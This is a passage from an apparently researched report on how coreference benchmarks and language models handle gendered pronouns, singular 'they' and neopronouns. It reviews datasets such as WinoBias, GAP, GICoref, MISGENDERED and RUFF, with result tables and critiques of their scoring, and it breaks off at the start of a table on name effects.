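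The main test used stories such as "Alex went running with Liz. They fell down." Participants had to say whether Alex fell down alone or both runners did. Neither answer is wrong. The table gives the share of answers in which "they" was Alex alone:

| Experiment and order of names | Pronouns stated | Names only |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Alex mentioned first | 50% | 19% |
| 2, Alex mentioned first | 37% | 22% |
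| 2, Alex mentioned second | 30% | 10% |
| 3, Alex mentioned first | 40% | 11% |
| 3, Alex mentioned second | 31% | 1% |

Stating the pronouns raised the share in every row. The effect was statistically significant in experiments 2 and 3 but not quite in experiment 1 (p = 0.09). When Alex was the only person in the story, both groups chose Alex at least 98% of the time.

The main analysis covered only the 150 people who had understood "they" as Alex in every practice story. This requirement excluded 24 of the 90 people who had learned only the names, compared with 9 of the 93 who had read the pronouns. Excluding them probably made the effect look smaller, because the names-only group lost more of the participants who resisted the singular reading. In experiment 3, four extra practice stories about Alex made no difference, so stating the pronouns had more effect than adding examples.

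If a benchmark used the running story as a test item, its answer key could depend on whether the annotators had been told about Alex. Even those who had been told would probably often choose the plural reading.

People who know someone's pronouns do not always use them either. The students in *Gender Competition* learned the pronouns of five cartoon characters, passed a memory check and had their mistakes corrected during practice. They still made gender errors on about 9% of trials when they told stories about the characters aloud. The students used "they" for the non-binary character at least as often as they used "he" or "she" for the others, but said it with more emphasis and less fluently.

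*Gender Competition* also describes an earlier analysis of 27 published articles about non-binary people. In these articles, writers used pronouns less often for the non-binary people than for people called "he" or "she", and used names and descriptions more. A benchmark that takes its pronouns from published text will therefore have fewer examples of "they" than expected from the number of articles.

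### Which clues do annotators rely on?

To study how people label pronouns in ordinary text, Cao and Daumé III took Wikipedia passages with one selected pronoun and two names, and asked crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk which name the pronoun referred to. An earlier dataset, GAP, used only passages in which the two names had the same gender, so that gender couldn't reveal the answer. The new dataset, MAP ("Maybe Ambiguous Pronoun"), has no such restriction because it was designed to measure how much people rely on gender when it is available.

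To do this, the researchers edited the passages in four ways, separately and in combination:

- They replaced "he" and "she" with "they", "xey" or "ze".
- They replaced people's names with random ones that had only an initial and a surname.
- They replaced gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as "sister" with "sibling".
- They deleted titles such as "Mrs".

One passage is about "Mrs. Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt", Lyndon B. Johnson's younger sister, who worked at the Library of Congress before "her brother" entered politics. After all four edits, she becomes M. Booth, the younger sibling of T. Schneider, and "her brother" becomes "their sibling". T. Schneider is still the 36th President of the United States, which most readers will take to mean a man. As Cao and Daumé III acknowledge, social gender can appear anywhere in a text, so no list of substitutions can remove it.

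They removed one kind of clue at a time from the original passages to see how much each mattered when all the others were present. They also started from the fully edited passages, restored "he" and "she", and then restored either the names, the gendered nouns or the titles. If people become more accurate when only the pronouns are restored, they must be using social gender, because the names, nouns and titles no longer give any help.

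The crowdworkers' accuracy fell significantly when the pronouns became neutral. Names were also an important clue, but removing gendered nouns or titles had no significant effect. Once the pronouns were neutral, accuracy was essentially the same with or without the other clues. This makes sense, since "Mrs" and "sister" can help a reader choose between two people only if the pronoun is gendered too. Workers were also less sure of their answers in the versions where they were less accurate. Five coreference programs run on the same passages mostly showed the same pattern, but were less accurate than the people.

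Cao and Daumé III conclude that gender-based inferences, especially from social stereotypes, influenced the workers' decisions most. The result shows that people use gender to decide whom a pronoun refers to, but the size of the drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. Replacing "she" with "they", "xey" or "ze" removes a clue about gender, but some of the drop could come from the new pronoun itself, which many readers find difficult with a named person or may never have seen.

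MAP's results for nouns and titles are weaker still, and they do not show that annotators ignore words like "mother" or "Mrs". Only 3% of the passages contained a title, so deleting every title could have changed overall accuracy by at most three percentage points. Only 49% contained a gendered noun, so a ten-point effect in those passages would have appeared as about five points overall.

The original pronouns were also all "he" or "she", so the experiment did not test how people label a text whose subject uses "they". Cao and Daumé III built a separate dataset, GICoref, from texts about non-binary and transgender people.

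### The annotator's grammar in the answer key

An annotator who marks "My mother said they were tired" as an error may be accurately reporting their own grammar, but that judgement isn't evidence about which pronoun the mother uses. Similarly, an annotator who decides that "she" can't refer to "my dad" may never have met a family like Susan Faludi's.

Benchmark designers often ask several annotators and keep the majority answer. This helps with careless mistakes but not with a grammar that most of the annotators share. If a designer drew panels of three at random from the 148 people in Camilliere and colleagues' study, only about 3% of the panels would have a majority from the 16 who accepted "they" for "my sister" and "Sophia". The other panels could agree almost perfectly and still mark the sentence wrong. The figure would differ for a younger group or one that knew the people's pronouns,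 and a group recruited today might well be more accepting.

Readers with a more permissive grammar can also misread a pronoun. If the mother has just put two children to bed, "they" in "My mother said they were tired" probably means the children, but a reader used to singular "they" could wrongly link it to her.

Working conditions may make annotators rely more on their first reaction. The MAP workers earned a dollar for ten passages, which took them seven minutes on average, or about 42 seconds per passage. That is enough time to read a few sentences and choose a name, but an annotator who is confused by a pronoun has little time to consider whether the problem is in the text or in their own expectations.

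## Why do two-gender benchmarks misdescribe some people?

In 2018, three groups of researchers published WinoBias, Winogender and GAP, which are tests for gender bias in coreference resolution. They tested whether programs did worse with "she" than with "he", and the programs often did. But WinoBias and GAP have no items about anyone who goes by another pronoun, and Winogender uses "they" only for unnamed people whose gender the sentence leaves open. A good score on these tests therefore doesn't show that a program can follow a memoir about a father called "she", or a profile of somebody who uses both "she" and "they".

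### How the three tests decide what is correct

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about people in 40 jobs. Each sentence mentions two people by their jobs and uses a pronoun for one of them. In one example, a salesperson sells books to a librarian "because she was trying to sell them". Only the salesperson was trying to sell anything, so the pronoun must refer to the salesperson, whether it is "she" or "he". The researchers wrote every sentence so that its meaning or grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to, regardless of the pronoun's gender.

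They then used American labour statistics to classify each job as stereotypically female if most of the people who do it are women, and as stereotypically male otherwise. Carpenters (2% women) and salespeople (48%) are therefore in the male group, and editors (52%) and secretaries (95%) are in the female group. A program passes if it is as accurate when the right answer goes against the stereotype as when it fits. The best neural program of the time failed badly, with an F1 score on the harder sentences of 76.0 when the answer fitted the stereotype and 49.4 when it did not. F1 combines precision, the share of a program's links that are right, with recall, the share of the right links that it finds.

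*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), an independent paper with the same main title, introduced a similar test called Winogender. In one pair of its sentences, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger. The first sentence says that "she", "he" or "they" knew it was too late, so the pronoun must refer to the paramedic. The second uses the same pronouns for someone who was already dead, who must be the passenger. The test has two such templates for each of 60 jobs. Each template is used with three pronouns and two ways of mentioning the other person ("the passenger" or "someone"), which makes 720 sentences.

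The researchers decided on the correct answers as they wrote the sentences, then had ten crowdworkers check each one. About 95% of the workers' answers matched the researchers' answers. The majority answer matched on all but two sentences, both of which contained "they".

Half of the sentences for each pronoun are about the worker and half about the other person, so a perfect program would link each pronoun to the job half the time. The three programs did this instead:

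| Program | "he" linked to the job | "she" linked to the job | "they" linked to the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 72% | 29% | 1% |
| Statistical | 71% | 63% | 50% |
| Neural | 87% | 80% | 36% |

A program can reach the 50% in the last column with the wrong half of the sentences, so the score is less impressive than it looks. The programs often linked "they" to neither person, and Rudinger and colleagues suggest that this happened because "they" can also be read as plural. Winogender also leaves out the uses of singular "they" that participants in Camilliere and colleagues' study rejected most often, such as "they" for "Sophia" or "my sister".

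*Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) describes GAP, a benchmark built from real Wikipedia passages. Each passage has a "he" or "she" and two names of the same gender. Three raters read each passage and chose the first name, the second, both, neither or "not sure". The researchers kept 4,454 passages, half with feminine pronouns. They measured bias by dividing a program's F1 on the feminine passages by its F1 on the masculine ones. The oldest program they tested scored 45.5 on the feminine passages and 55.4 on the masculine ones, a ratio of 0.82.

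### People who drop out before the scoring

These tests leave people out partly because their source material did. Cao and Daumé III looked at 13 English coreference datasets, including GAP. The instructions for seven of them gave annotators examples with pronouns, in which "he" appeared 37 times, "she" nine times and "they" seven times, though "they" never referred to a specific person. No instructions used a neopronoun, and a search of the datasets found none. Many datasets rely on news, and the *Washington Post* added singular "they" to its style guide only in late 2015, followed by the Associated Press in 2017. Software can add to the problem. The standard tool that Cao and Daumé III used to split text into words handled "they're" correctly but often failed on "xey're".

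Later filtering can remove other people from a benchmark. GAP's raters answered "both" for 1,016 of 8,604 passages (12%), meaning the two names belonged to the same person. Many of these passages were about women with a stage name and a married name. The researchers discarded all 1,016, which makes sense for a test of choosing between two people. But the same rule would discard passages about a drag performer who appears under two names, or a trans woman whose biography mentions the name she used before transition, so a program would lose no points for wrongly treating those names as two people.

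Some passages about drag performers and trans women might never reach GAP's raters. The two names in a passage must have the same gender, and when both names belong to one such person, they often don't. Cao and Daumé III point out that it is unclear what GAP's designers meant by "gender" here or how they determined it.

### Guessing gender from names and old records

Many older coreference programs looked up the gender of names and nouns in a list. Bergsma and Lin published the most common list in 2006. They used an automatic method to link names and nouns to pronouns in a large collection of web news, then counted how often each name or noun went with "he", "she", "it" or "they". "Bill Clinton", for example, went with "he" 97.7% of the time. Researchers mostly treated the four counts as male, female, neuter and plural, so the list had no category for a single person called "they".

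Cao and Daumé III looked up the names of 104 non-binary people whose pronouns were on Wikipedia. Most of their full names were missing or rare in the list, so the lookup usually relied on the first name. Of the 41 people who used only "they", the list classed about 71% as male or female and 5% as plural. It was correct for half of the 36 people who used only "she" or only "he". The list would surely do better on a random sample of the public, but it would still be wrong about many of the people for whom a program most needs to get the pronoun from the text.

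Names are also a poor guide to gender across languages. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021), which reviewed 304 papers, reports that Andrea is a man's name in Italian but a woman's in English and German, and that many Chinese and Turkish first names are neutral. Stańczak and Augenstein conclude that inferring gender from names tends to be imprecise and neglects non-binary people.

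A record of someone's gender can also become outdated. Cao and Daumé III give the example of a program that reads job applications. If a candidate has transitioned and now uses "he", the program may fail to connect him with jobs he held under another pronoun. Similarly, some researchers collect people's old social media posts and assume that the gender recorded at the time is still correct.

To find out how common such assumptions were, Cao and Daumé III randomly sampled 150 papers that mention "gender" from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Some date from the 1980s. Not every question applied to every paper, so the totals in the table differ.

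| What the papers did | All papers | Coreference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed that social gender is binary | 78 of 84 | 17 of 18 |
| Assumed that a person's gender never changes | 70 of 74 | 14 of 14 |
| Distinguished gender in language from social gender | 3 of 27 | 1 of 18 |
| Allowed for neopronouns or "they" for a specific person | 2 of 56 | 1 of 14 |

Two of the papers with binary assumptions were by Daumé himself. Most researchers in the sample probably never thought they were taking a position on gender. A paper only had to use a name list to be counted as assuming that gender never changes. The audit covers research up to about 2019, but Stańczak and Augenstein's survey of papers up to June 2021 also found that most work treated gender as binary.

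### One person counted as two

A program built on the assumption that all the gendered words for a person agree will treat a mismatch as evidence of a second person. Cao and Daumé III tried two programs on a sentence that begins "As the son of a military father, she faced many challenges", and neither linked "she" to "the son". The sentence mentions no one else "she" could plausibly refer to, and a human reader would probably work out that the writer is describing a trans woman.

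The same two programs also failed on a text in which Tom and Mary are at home and "Tom regards herself in the mirror". Both linked "herself" to Mary, although grammatically it can only refer to Tom.

Test designers can build the same expectation into an answer key. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) translated short English stories and asked native speakers of the target languages how many people each translation mentioned. In their example story, the correct count is one when "her" day is going well and the architect discusses "her" career, but two when the second pronoun is "his".

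This rule works for the experiment because every English story was about one person with one pronoun. A switch in the translation was therefore a mistake, and readers might have thought there was a second architect. It would be a bad rule for text in general. A profile of an architect who uses both "she" and "he" could contain exactly the second version, and the correct count would be one person.

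Researchers can also study mismatches instead of removing them. In *Crossing the Gender Binary*, Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026) hid the words "man", "woman" and "person" in sentences from novels, had a language model suggest replacements, and examined the suggestions of another gender as results. In general fiction, 16.8% of the suggestions for "woman" were masculine, while 8.2% of those for "man" were feminine. They would have missed this difference if they had discarded the mismatches as errors, although the study is about words and not about anyone's identity.

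### How a system can fail these people and score 97.5%

Suppose a test has 1,000 mentions of people, and 25 of them involve a noun-pronoun mismatch, a neopronoun or a person who uses two sets of pronouns. A system that gets all 25 wrong and everything else right scores 97.5%. A second system that gets 20 of the 25 right but makes 20 mistakes among the other 975 also scores 97.5%. Someone comparing only their averages would have no reason to prefer either system, though the first fails every time on one group of people.

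If a designer leaves the 25 cases out, the first system scores 100% and the second 97.9%, so the first now looks better even though it fails everyone in those cases.

Real scores can also be insensitive to changes in gendered pronouns. Cao and Daumé III changed every "she" to "he" in the reference translations from several translation tests. BLEU, a common score based on matching sequences of words, fell by only 0.67% on average. About 17% of the sentences contained "he" or "she", and even on those BLEU fell by only about 3.1%.

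### GICoref, a test with other pronouns

Cao and Daumé III built GICoref to test how programs handle the kinds of text that earlier datasets lack. Its 95 documents are Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction used with its writers' permission. Forms of "he" make up 27% of the pronouns, forms of "she" 20%, forms of "they" 35% and neopronouns 18%. Some people in the texts change their name or pronouns partway through.

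The two researchers labelled every document separately and then settled their differences. Their original labels agreed closely, with an F1 of 92% when they scored one set against the other. Most disagreements arose because one of them missed a mention. They found only about three ambiguous cases in the whole dataset, so careful readers can nearly always follow these texts.

Five programs did much worse. The table gives their F1 for linking mentions correctly, then the share of each kind of pronoun they recognized as referring to something. A program could recognize "xe" in this sense and still link it to the wrong person.

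| Program | F1 for links | "he" and "she" found | "they" found | Neopronouns found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 | 33.9% | 96.4% | 93.0% | 25.4% |
| Hugging Face | 33.6% | 95.4% | 85.0% | 21.1% |
| Stanford, rule-based | 32.5% | 97.6% | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| Stanford, statistical | 34.3% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 20.4% |
| Stanford, neural | 34.2% | 96.6% | 90.1% | 0.0% |

All five programs found at least 95% of "he" and "she". On average, they found about 90% of "they" but only 13% of neopronouns. The F1 scores barely reflect this gap. Stanford's neural program found no neopronouns, yet its F1 was slightly higher than that of the AI2 program, which found a quarter of them. Nearly a fifth of the pronouns in this dataset are neopronouns. In ordinary news, where they are rarer, the effect on the overall score would be too small to notice.

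The same Stanford program scores about 60% on a standard coreference test. The difference should not be attributed entirely to gender, because fan fiction and magazine articles differ from the standard test in many other ways. The five programs also date from 2010 to 2017, so their scores are weak evidence of how a language model from 2026 would perform.

GICoref's labels are still useful because they explicitly mark misgendering and deadnames (names that transgender people used before transition). In one of the stories, a student called Frisk uses "they", but the teacher says "Felix" and "his". An ordinary answer key can only group these words with the other references to Frisk or keep them separate. Grouping them treats a deadname as a correct way to refer to Frisk, which could be harmful if Frisk were a real person. Keeping them separate takes points from a program that correctly works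 out whom the teacher means.

Cao and Daumé III scored the programs both ways and published the scores that kept the wrong references separate. The choice changed each score by less than 0.2 percentage points, because only 0.6% of the references to people misgendered or deadnamed someone. These errors could harm the people concerned much more than that figure suggests, but the scoring method treats all references similarly.

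The researchers also treated a drag performer and their persona as one person, just as Christopher Wallace and The Notorious B.I.G. are one person. They would not do the same for an actor and a film character such as Carrie, whom several actors have played. GICoref therefore keeps drag cases, which GAP's rules would tend to remove.

### Later repairs

Other researchers have since repaired parts of the 2018 tests. *Recognition of They/Them as Singular Personal Pronouns in Coreference Resolution* (Baumler and Rudinger, 2022) introduced WinoNB, a set of sentences that tests whether programs recognize "they" as one person's pronoun. The publicly available programs that Baumler and Rudinger tried tended to read "they" as plural. This supports the explanation that Rudinger and colleagues offered in 2018 for the poor results on "they".

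Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) published *WinoPron*, a corrected version of the Winogender sentences. Winogender had treated forms such as "he", "him" and "his" as interchangeable, so some of the differences researchers measured between jobs or pronouns may have been differences in grammatical form. It also contained typing errors and sentences that broke the test's own rules. WinoPron balances the forms and adds the neopronoun "xe". All the models they tested had more trouble with object forms such as "him" than with the others, and a model's bias could differ between "him" and "his".

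These tests include more people, but each mostly fixes one omission. WinoPron sentences pair a single pronoun with nouns such as "the paramedic", so they don't test how a model handles "my dad" and "she", or a person who is "she" in one paragraph and "they" in the next. The tests' published results also come from models well behind those of late 2026. A current model may well do much better on the same sentences, but this would need to be tested.

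### Why researchers still choose two genders

Researchers in 2026 know about these criticisms and often use two genders anyway. Their reasons are mostly practical.

Official statistics are one reason. For *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the open language model OLMo 3 write stories about people in 15 jobs at four stages of its training. When the prompt left the person's gender open, the final version's odds of writing about a woman were about three times those of the earliest version. The researchers say they used a binary design because they compared the stories with US employment figures, which count only men and women. They acknowledge that the study doesn't measure how models represent non-binary people, and call for job benchmarks that don't depend on binary census categories. Stańczak also co-wrote the 2021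 survey that criticized binary research, so the choice wasn't made in ignorance of the problem.

The design is a problem even for the question the researchers asked. A second model labelled the main character of each story as male, female or "none", and the researchers left out the "none" stories when they calculated the odds. A story that called its character "they" throughout would probably have been labelled "none". If training had made the model write more such stories, the odds would not reflect the change. Counting the "none" stories would not solve this, since some stories are in the first person and give no clue to gender.

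Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, included non-binary answers in their scoring. They gave ten recent models phrases that a child might write, such as one about a favourite doll, and asked each model to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. They scored a girl as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary child as 0.5. When a model described a transgender child, they used the child's stated identity, so a trans boy counted as a boy.

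They then calculated the answers' average distance from the stereotype. For the doll, the stereotypical answer is 1, so "girl" is at a distance of 0, "boy" at 1 and "non-binary" at 0.5. A model that always answered "non-binary" would average 0.5, but so would a model that answered "girl" half the time and "boy" half the time and never answered "non-binary". The scale measures whether a model follows stereotypes about boys and girls, which was the purpose of the study, but not how often it gives any other answer. In their second experiment, about whether violence against a person could be justified, the person was always a woman or a man.

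Another reason to use only two genders is to keep the comparison controlled. Changing "he" to "she" in a Winogender sentence changes little except gender. Changing "he" to "they" also introduces a possible plural and often a different verb form, such as "were" instead of "was". If a program then gives a different answer, it is harder to know why. Mohammed and colleagues similarly used only "he" and "she" in their translated stories to control for known weaknesses of the models, and they acknowledge that this excludes singular "they" and neopronouns. That is a sensible way to isolate one kind of translation error, but it leaves out the pronouns on which translations may be worst.

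The best statistical argument for a two-gender benchmark is that other cases are often too few to score precisely. If a system gets 20 of 25 such cases right, its score is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%. With 975 cases, the interval for the same score would be about 77% to 82%. A researcher comparing two systems on 25 cases could easily mistake luck for a real difference. The uncertainty may be even greater than the interval suggests, because the calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and 25 mentions of one person in one article are not.

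This argument is weaker when a system fails completely. If it gets none of 25 independent cases right, the confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 0% to about 13%, which is enough to show that it handles them badly. Researchers can also deliberately collect more cases. In 2018, two groups found that women were scarce in their data. The passages that Webster and colleagues first extracted from Wikipedia had nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one, and Zhao and colleagues found that selecting the documents with more women from an existing dataset would leave very few to test on. To measure bias against women, Webster and colleagues sampled more feminine passages until the numbers were equal, and Zhao and colleagues wrote new sentences. Cao and Daumé III similarly sought out other pronouns when they chose the texts for GICoref.

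### What a binary test can support

A binary test can give good evidence that a system treats "he" and "she" differently. In the Winogender study, the rule-based program gave different answers for 68% of the sentence pairs that differed only in those two pronouns. The statistical program did so for 28% and the neural program for 13%. Both sentences in each pair had the same correct answer, so these differences show a fault in the programs regardless of how many genders there are.

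Passing a bias test shows much less than failing one. Rudinger and colleagues say that their sentences can demonstrate bias but can't prove that a system has none, and Zhao and colleagues say the same of theirs. One reason is that bias depends on the text. The program with a ratio of 0.82 on GAP, meaning that it did worse with feminine pronouns, had a ratio of 1.12 on OntoNotes, an older and more general dataset, where it did worse with masculine ones. So even a claim about bias between men and women should specify the kind of text tested.

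Equal scores can also both be low. Zhao and colleagues got their neural program to pass WinoBias, with an F1 of 63.9 on the harder sentences that fit the stereotypes and 62.8 on those that go against them. The program treated "he" and "she" almost equally but still made many mistakes with both.

The debiasing relied partly on adding a second copy of the training texts in which "she" became "he", "mother" became "father", and so on. This is a reasonable way to stop a program from learning that doctors are men. But the swap leaves singular "they" unchanged and adds no neopronouns to texts that had none. The program had no new kinds of pronoun to learn from, so calling it "debiased" is justified only for "he" and "she".

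## How well do language models keep to a person's stated pronouns?

A coreference program only has to recognize whom "xe" refers to, but a chatbot drafting a letter about someone who uses "xe" must also write "xe", "xem" and "xyr" in the right places, even when the letter mentions other people. Researchers call this ability pronoun fidelity. In 2023, most language models almost entirely lacked it for neopronouns. By 2025, the best models nearly always chose the right pronoun in short texts about one person. There is less evidence about texts with several people, and hardly any about a person who uses two sets of pronouns.

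### Three kinds of test

Each item in *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) states a person's pronouns and then leaves a gap for one of them. One item gives Aamari's pronouns as xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself and continues, "Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to ___?" The right answer is "xem". The benchmark covers "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns, each in five grammatical forms. With 500 first names, ten sentences per form and several ways of stating the pronouns, it has 3.8 million items. For each item, Hossain and colleagues tried all 11 pronouns in the gap and counted as the model's answer the one it gave the highest probability.

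*I'm fully who I am* (Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues, 2023) presents TANGO, a dataset of openings for a model to continue. One opening is "Casey is an American actor and they are known for their roles in film." It doesn't explicitly declare Casey's pronouns, so the model has to infer them from "they" and "their". The researchers compare the first pronoun in the model's continuation with the one in the opening, and count a mismatch such as "He lives in Chicago" as misgendering.

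This rule gives a wrong result if the first pronoun refers to Casey's sister. Ovalle and colleagues adopted it because the coreference software they tried was unreliable with "they" and neopronouns. The rule agreed with human annotators on 85% to 95% of texts, depending on the model. The annotators themselves mislabelled neopronouns 45% of the time before a short lesson and 17% of the time after it.

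*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) presents the third benchmark, RUFF. An item might begin, "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full." Later, someone asks the accountant about "___ charges for preparing tax returns", and the correct answer is "her". Harder versions put up to five sentences about a taxpayer who uses "they" in between, but the answer stays the same because the charges are still the accountant's. Two people each filled in 600 of these gaps and got 99.8% right.

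The right answer in RUFF is always the first pronoun in the text, so a program that just copied it would score 100%. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model has worked out who is who, though a low score is much better evidence that it has not.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

Hossain and colleagues tested 19 models, including versions of GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA. On average, the models chose the correct pronoun 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. The neopronoun score is slightly below the roughly 9% expected from choosing at random among 11 pronouns.

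Accuracy varied widely around the averages. The smallest version of OPT, an open model from Meta, scored 21.2% on "they", and the largest version in the study scored 94.2%. Some models also improved when the prompt included solved examples. With 20 examples, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on neopronouns rose from 16.5% to 64.7%. But just two examples cut the same model's accuracy on "they" from 92.5% to 66.1%.

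In the TANGO study, the models kept to the pronoun in the opening this often:

| Model | "he" or "she" | "they" | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-Neo | 84% | 37% | 17% |
| OPT | 94% | 47% | 61% |
| ChatGPT, early 2023 | 96% | 95% | 74% |

OPT's 61% overstates how well it did, because the model often just repeated the opening. ChatGPT's results show that the best chatbot of the time no longer had the older models' trouble with "they".

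The three older models kept to "they" more often for a person referred to by a description, such as "the cellist in my orchestra", than for a person referred to by name, by 1, 14 and 45 percentage points. Camilliere and colleagues found a similar preference in human readers, so the models may have learned it from human-written text.

Gautam and colleagues tested 37 model versions on RUFF. When the text mentioned only one person, the best model was right 95% of the time. Adding one sentence about another person with a different pronoun lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five such sentences, the largest Llama 2 model was right only 37% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the test's four pronouns.

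A far smaller model, MosaicBERT, still scored 87% on the same items. MosaicBERT can use the words on both sides of a gap, while Llama 2 predicts each word only from those before it. Most chatbots work like Llama 2, so Llama 2's result is more relevant to them.

### What newer models have changed

In *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), Tang, Ding and colleagues repeated the MISGENDERED test with five newer models, using the versions available in July 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for prompts that included solved examples.

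| Model | "he" | "they" | "xe" | All items | All items, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 98.2 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 99.1 | 100 | 96.9 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 94.2 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 92.5 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 64.4 | 55.7 | 66.9 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 24.0 | 46.5 | 27.8 | 88.5 |

The averages of 34.2% and 7.7% therefore do not describe the best models of 2025, let alone those of late 2026. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet also did not generally do worse with neopronouns than with "he" and "she". Claude got every "xe" item right but missed about a tenth of the "he" items. Part of the improvement since 2023 could come from a change of method, since the newer models apparently wrote their answers instead of having 11 options ranked by probability, but that could not plausibly account for a rise from 8% to more than 95%.

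DeepSeek-V3's results are odd. The model probably often misunderstood the task or answered in the wrong format, since its accuracy on "he" rose to 77.9% once it had seen examples. If so, the 27.8% is a poor measure of how well it handles pronouns. Tang and colleagues suggest that it may have had less English training data, but this seems less likely because a model that can hold a conversation in English surely knows how to use "he".

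Models keep to stated pronouns less well in free writing. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, tested 22 models, partly with openings adapted from TANGO and extended to 11 pronoun sets. They measured the share of pronouns in each model's text that came from the same set as those in the opening. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 0.75, GPT-4o 0.73, GPT-4 0.65 and GPT-2 0.22. They ran most of the closed models in 2024 and Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025.

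GPT-4o scored about 97% when filling gaps and 73% in free writing. Scoring probably explains some of that difference, because a story about Casey may mention other people, whose pronouns would count as errors. Nearly half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's texts contained no pronouns, which lowered its score, although repeating "Casey" doesn't misgender anybody. Some respondents to the Gender Census prefer to be referred to by name instead of by pronoun.

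The index is less informative than these accuracy figures. Shan and colleagues turn each model's accuracies on the 11 sets into a pronoun score with the formula 1 / (1 + CV), where CV is the standard deviation of the accuracies divided by their mean. This formula rewards evenness so strongly that a much less accurate model can score higher. A model that was right 20% of the time for every set would have a CV of zero and get the full score of 1. A model that was always right for "he", "she" and "they", and right 80% of the time for each neopronoun, would get about 0.91.

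The index then averages this score with six others, including ones for toxic language and for whether a model solves mathematics problems equally well regardless of the pronouns in them. Two of the six concern unsupported gendering. The researchers give a model sentences such as "My friend is a doctor" and count the pronouns it goes on to use. The ideal result is equal use of every pronoun set except "they", which the researchers exclude because models use it so often, so a model that used "xe" for a tenth of unknown doctors would score well. A model that always used "they" would have no pronouns left to score, even though "they" assumes the least about the friend.

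### Texts about more than one person

RUFF's main finding has held up better than the averages from MISGENDERED, at least in open models. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six pairs of models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One model in each pair had extra training on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, mostly in mathematics, code and logic. Across six datasets, this training raised accuracy by 31% in relative terms, which is about the size of a rise from 40% to 52%. Accuracy still fell when a RUFF item mentioned a second person, and most models did only slightly better than random guessing on the tests where Gautam could calculate a guessing rate.

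The 70-billion-parameter Llama model got worse on MISGENDERED and on the RUFF items about one person after the extra training. It was the only model of the six that had already learned to follow instructions, so some of the other models' gains may have come from learning to answer the question at all.

German has more gender cues than English because its articles and nouns also mark gender. "Die Tierärztin", for instance, is a female vet. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) presents a German version of RUFF with "er" (he), "sie" (she) and two neopronouns, "xier" and "en". Given only "die Tierärztin", the models almost always chose "sie". Given a gender-neutral form such as "dier Tierarzt\*in", they almost never chose a neopronoun unless the text had already used one.

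Adding a sentence about another person lowered accuracy for all four pronoun sets, even though the noun next to the gap still indicated the right answer. In most errors, the model repeated the other person's pronoun. Human annotators filled in 600 of these gaps without a mistake.

The models in these 2026 studies date from early 2025 or before, and none is close to the leading models of late 2026. The newer models may well keep several people's pronouns apart easily, but there seem to be no published RUFF scores for them.

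### Why models choose the wrong pronoun

One cause is that neopronouns are rare in training text. A language model learns by predicting words in a huge collection of text, and it comes to give each word a higher probability in the kinds of places where that word tends to appear. Hossain and colleagues counted documents in C4, the collection of web text on which the T5 models trained, and found about 552.7 million containing "he" and 2.5 million containing "xe", or roughly 220 to one. The real gap is larger, since many documents with a neopronoun's spelling don't use it as a pronoun. For "co", one of the top results was an advertisement for a sign company in Colorado. When "xe" has hardly ever appeared as a pronoun in training, the model gives it a very low probability, and the statement "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem" has to raise that probability enough for the model to use it.

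Rarity also affects how a model processes a pronoun. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into pieces from a fixed list. Many tokenizers build this list with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often. "Her" is so common that it soon becomes one piece, while the rarer "xem" might remain split into "x" and "em". Those fragments appear mostly inside other words in the training text, so what the model learns about them has little to do with pronouns.

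*Tokenization Matters* (2023), a paper by Ovalle and other colleagues, linked this splitting to misgendering. Models that could not handle neopronouns grammatically as pronouns were also more likely to misgender people. The TANGO results include an example of such a grammatical failure. In 43% of the cases where models used "fae" as a subject, they wrote "the fae" or "a fae", as if it were a noun. (It is also an English word for fairies.)

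*Tokenization Matters* describes a remedy called pronoun tokenization parity, which makes the tokenizer treat a neopronoun as it treats "she", so that "xem" stays whole. A second remedy uses what the model has already learned about familiar pronouns to teach it the new ones. Splitting a neopronoun doesn't by itself make it impossible for a model to use. "Xe" is often split in two, yet in the RUFF study the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 96% on it when the text had just used it and mentioned nobody else.

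Names can also override a stated pronoun. Hossain and colleagues found these accuracies for different kinds of American names:

| Kind of name | Stated pronoun "she" | Stated pronoun "he" | Stated pronoun "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
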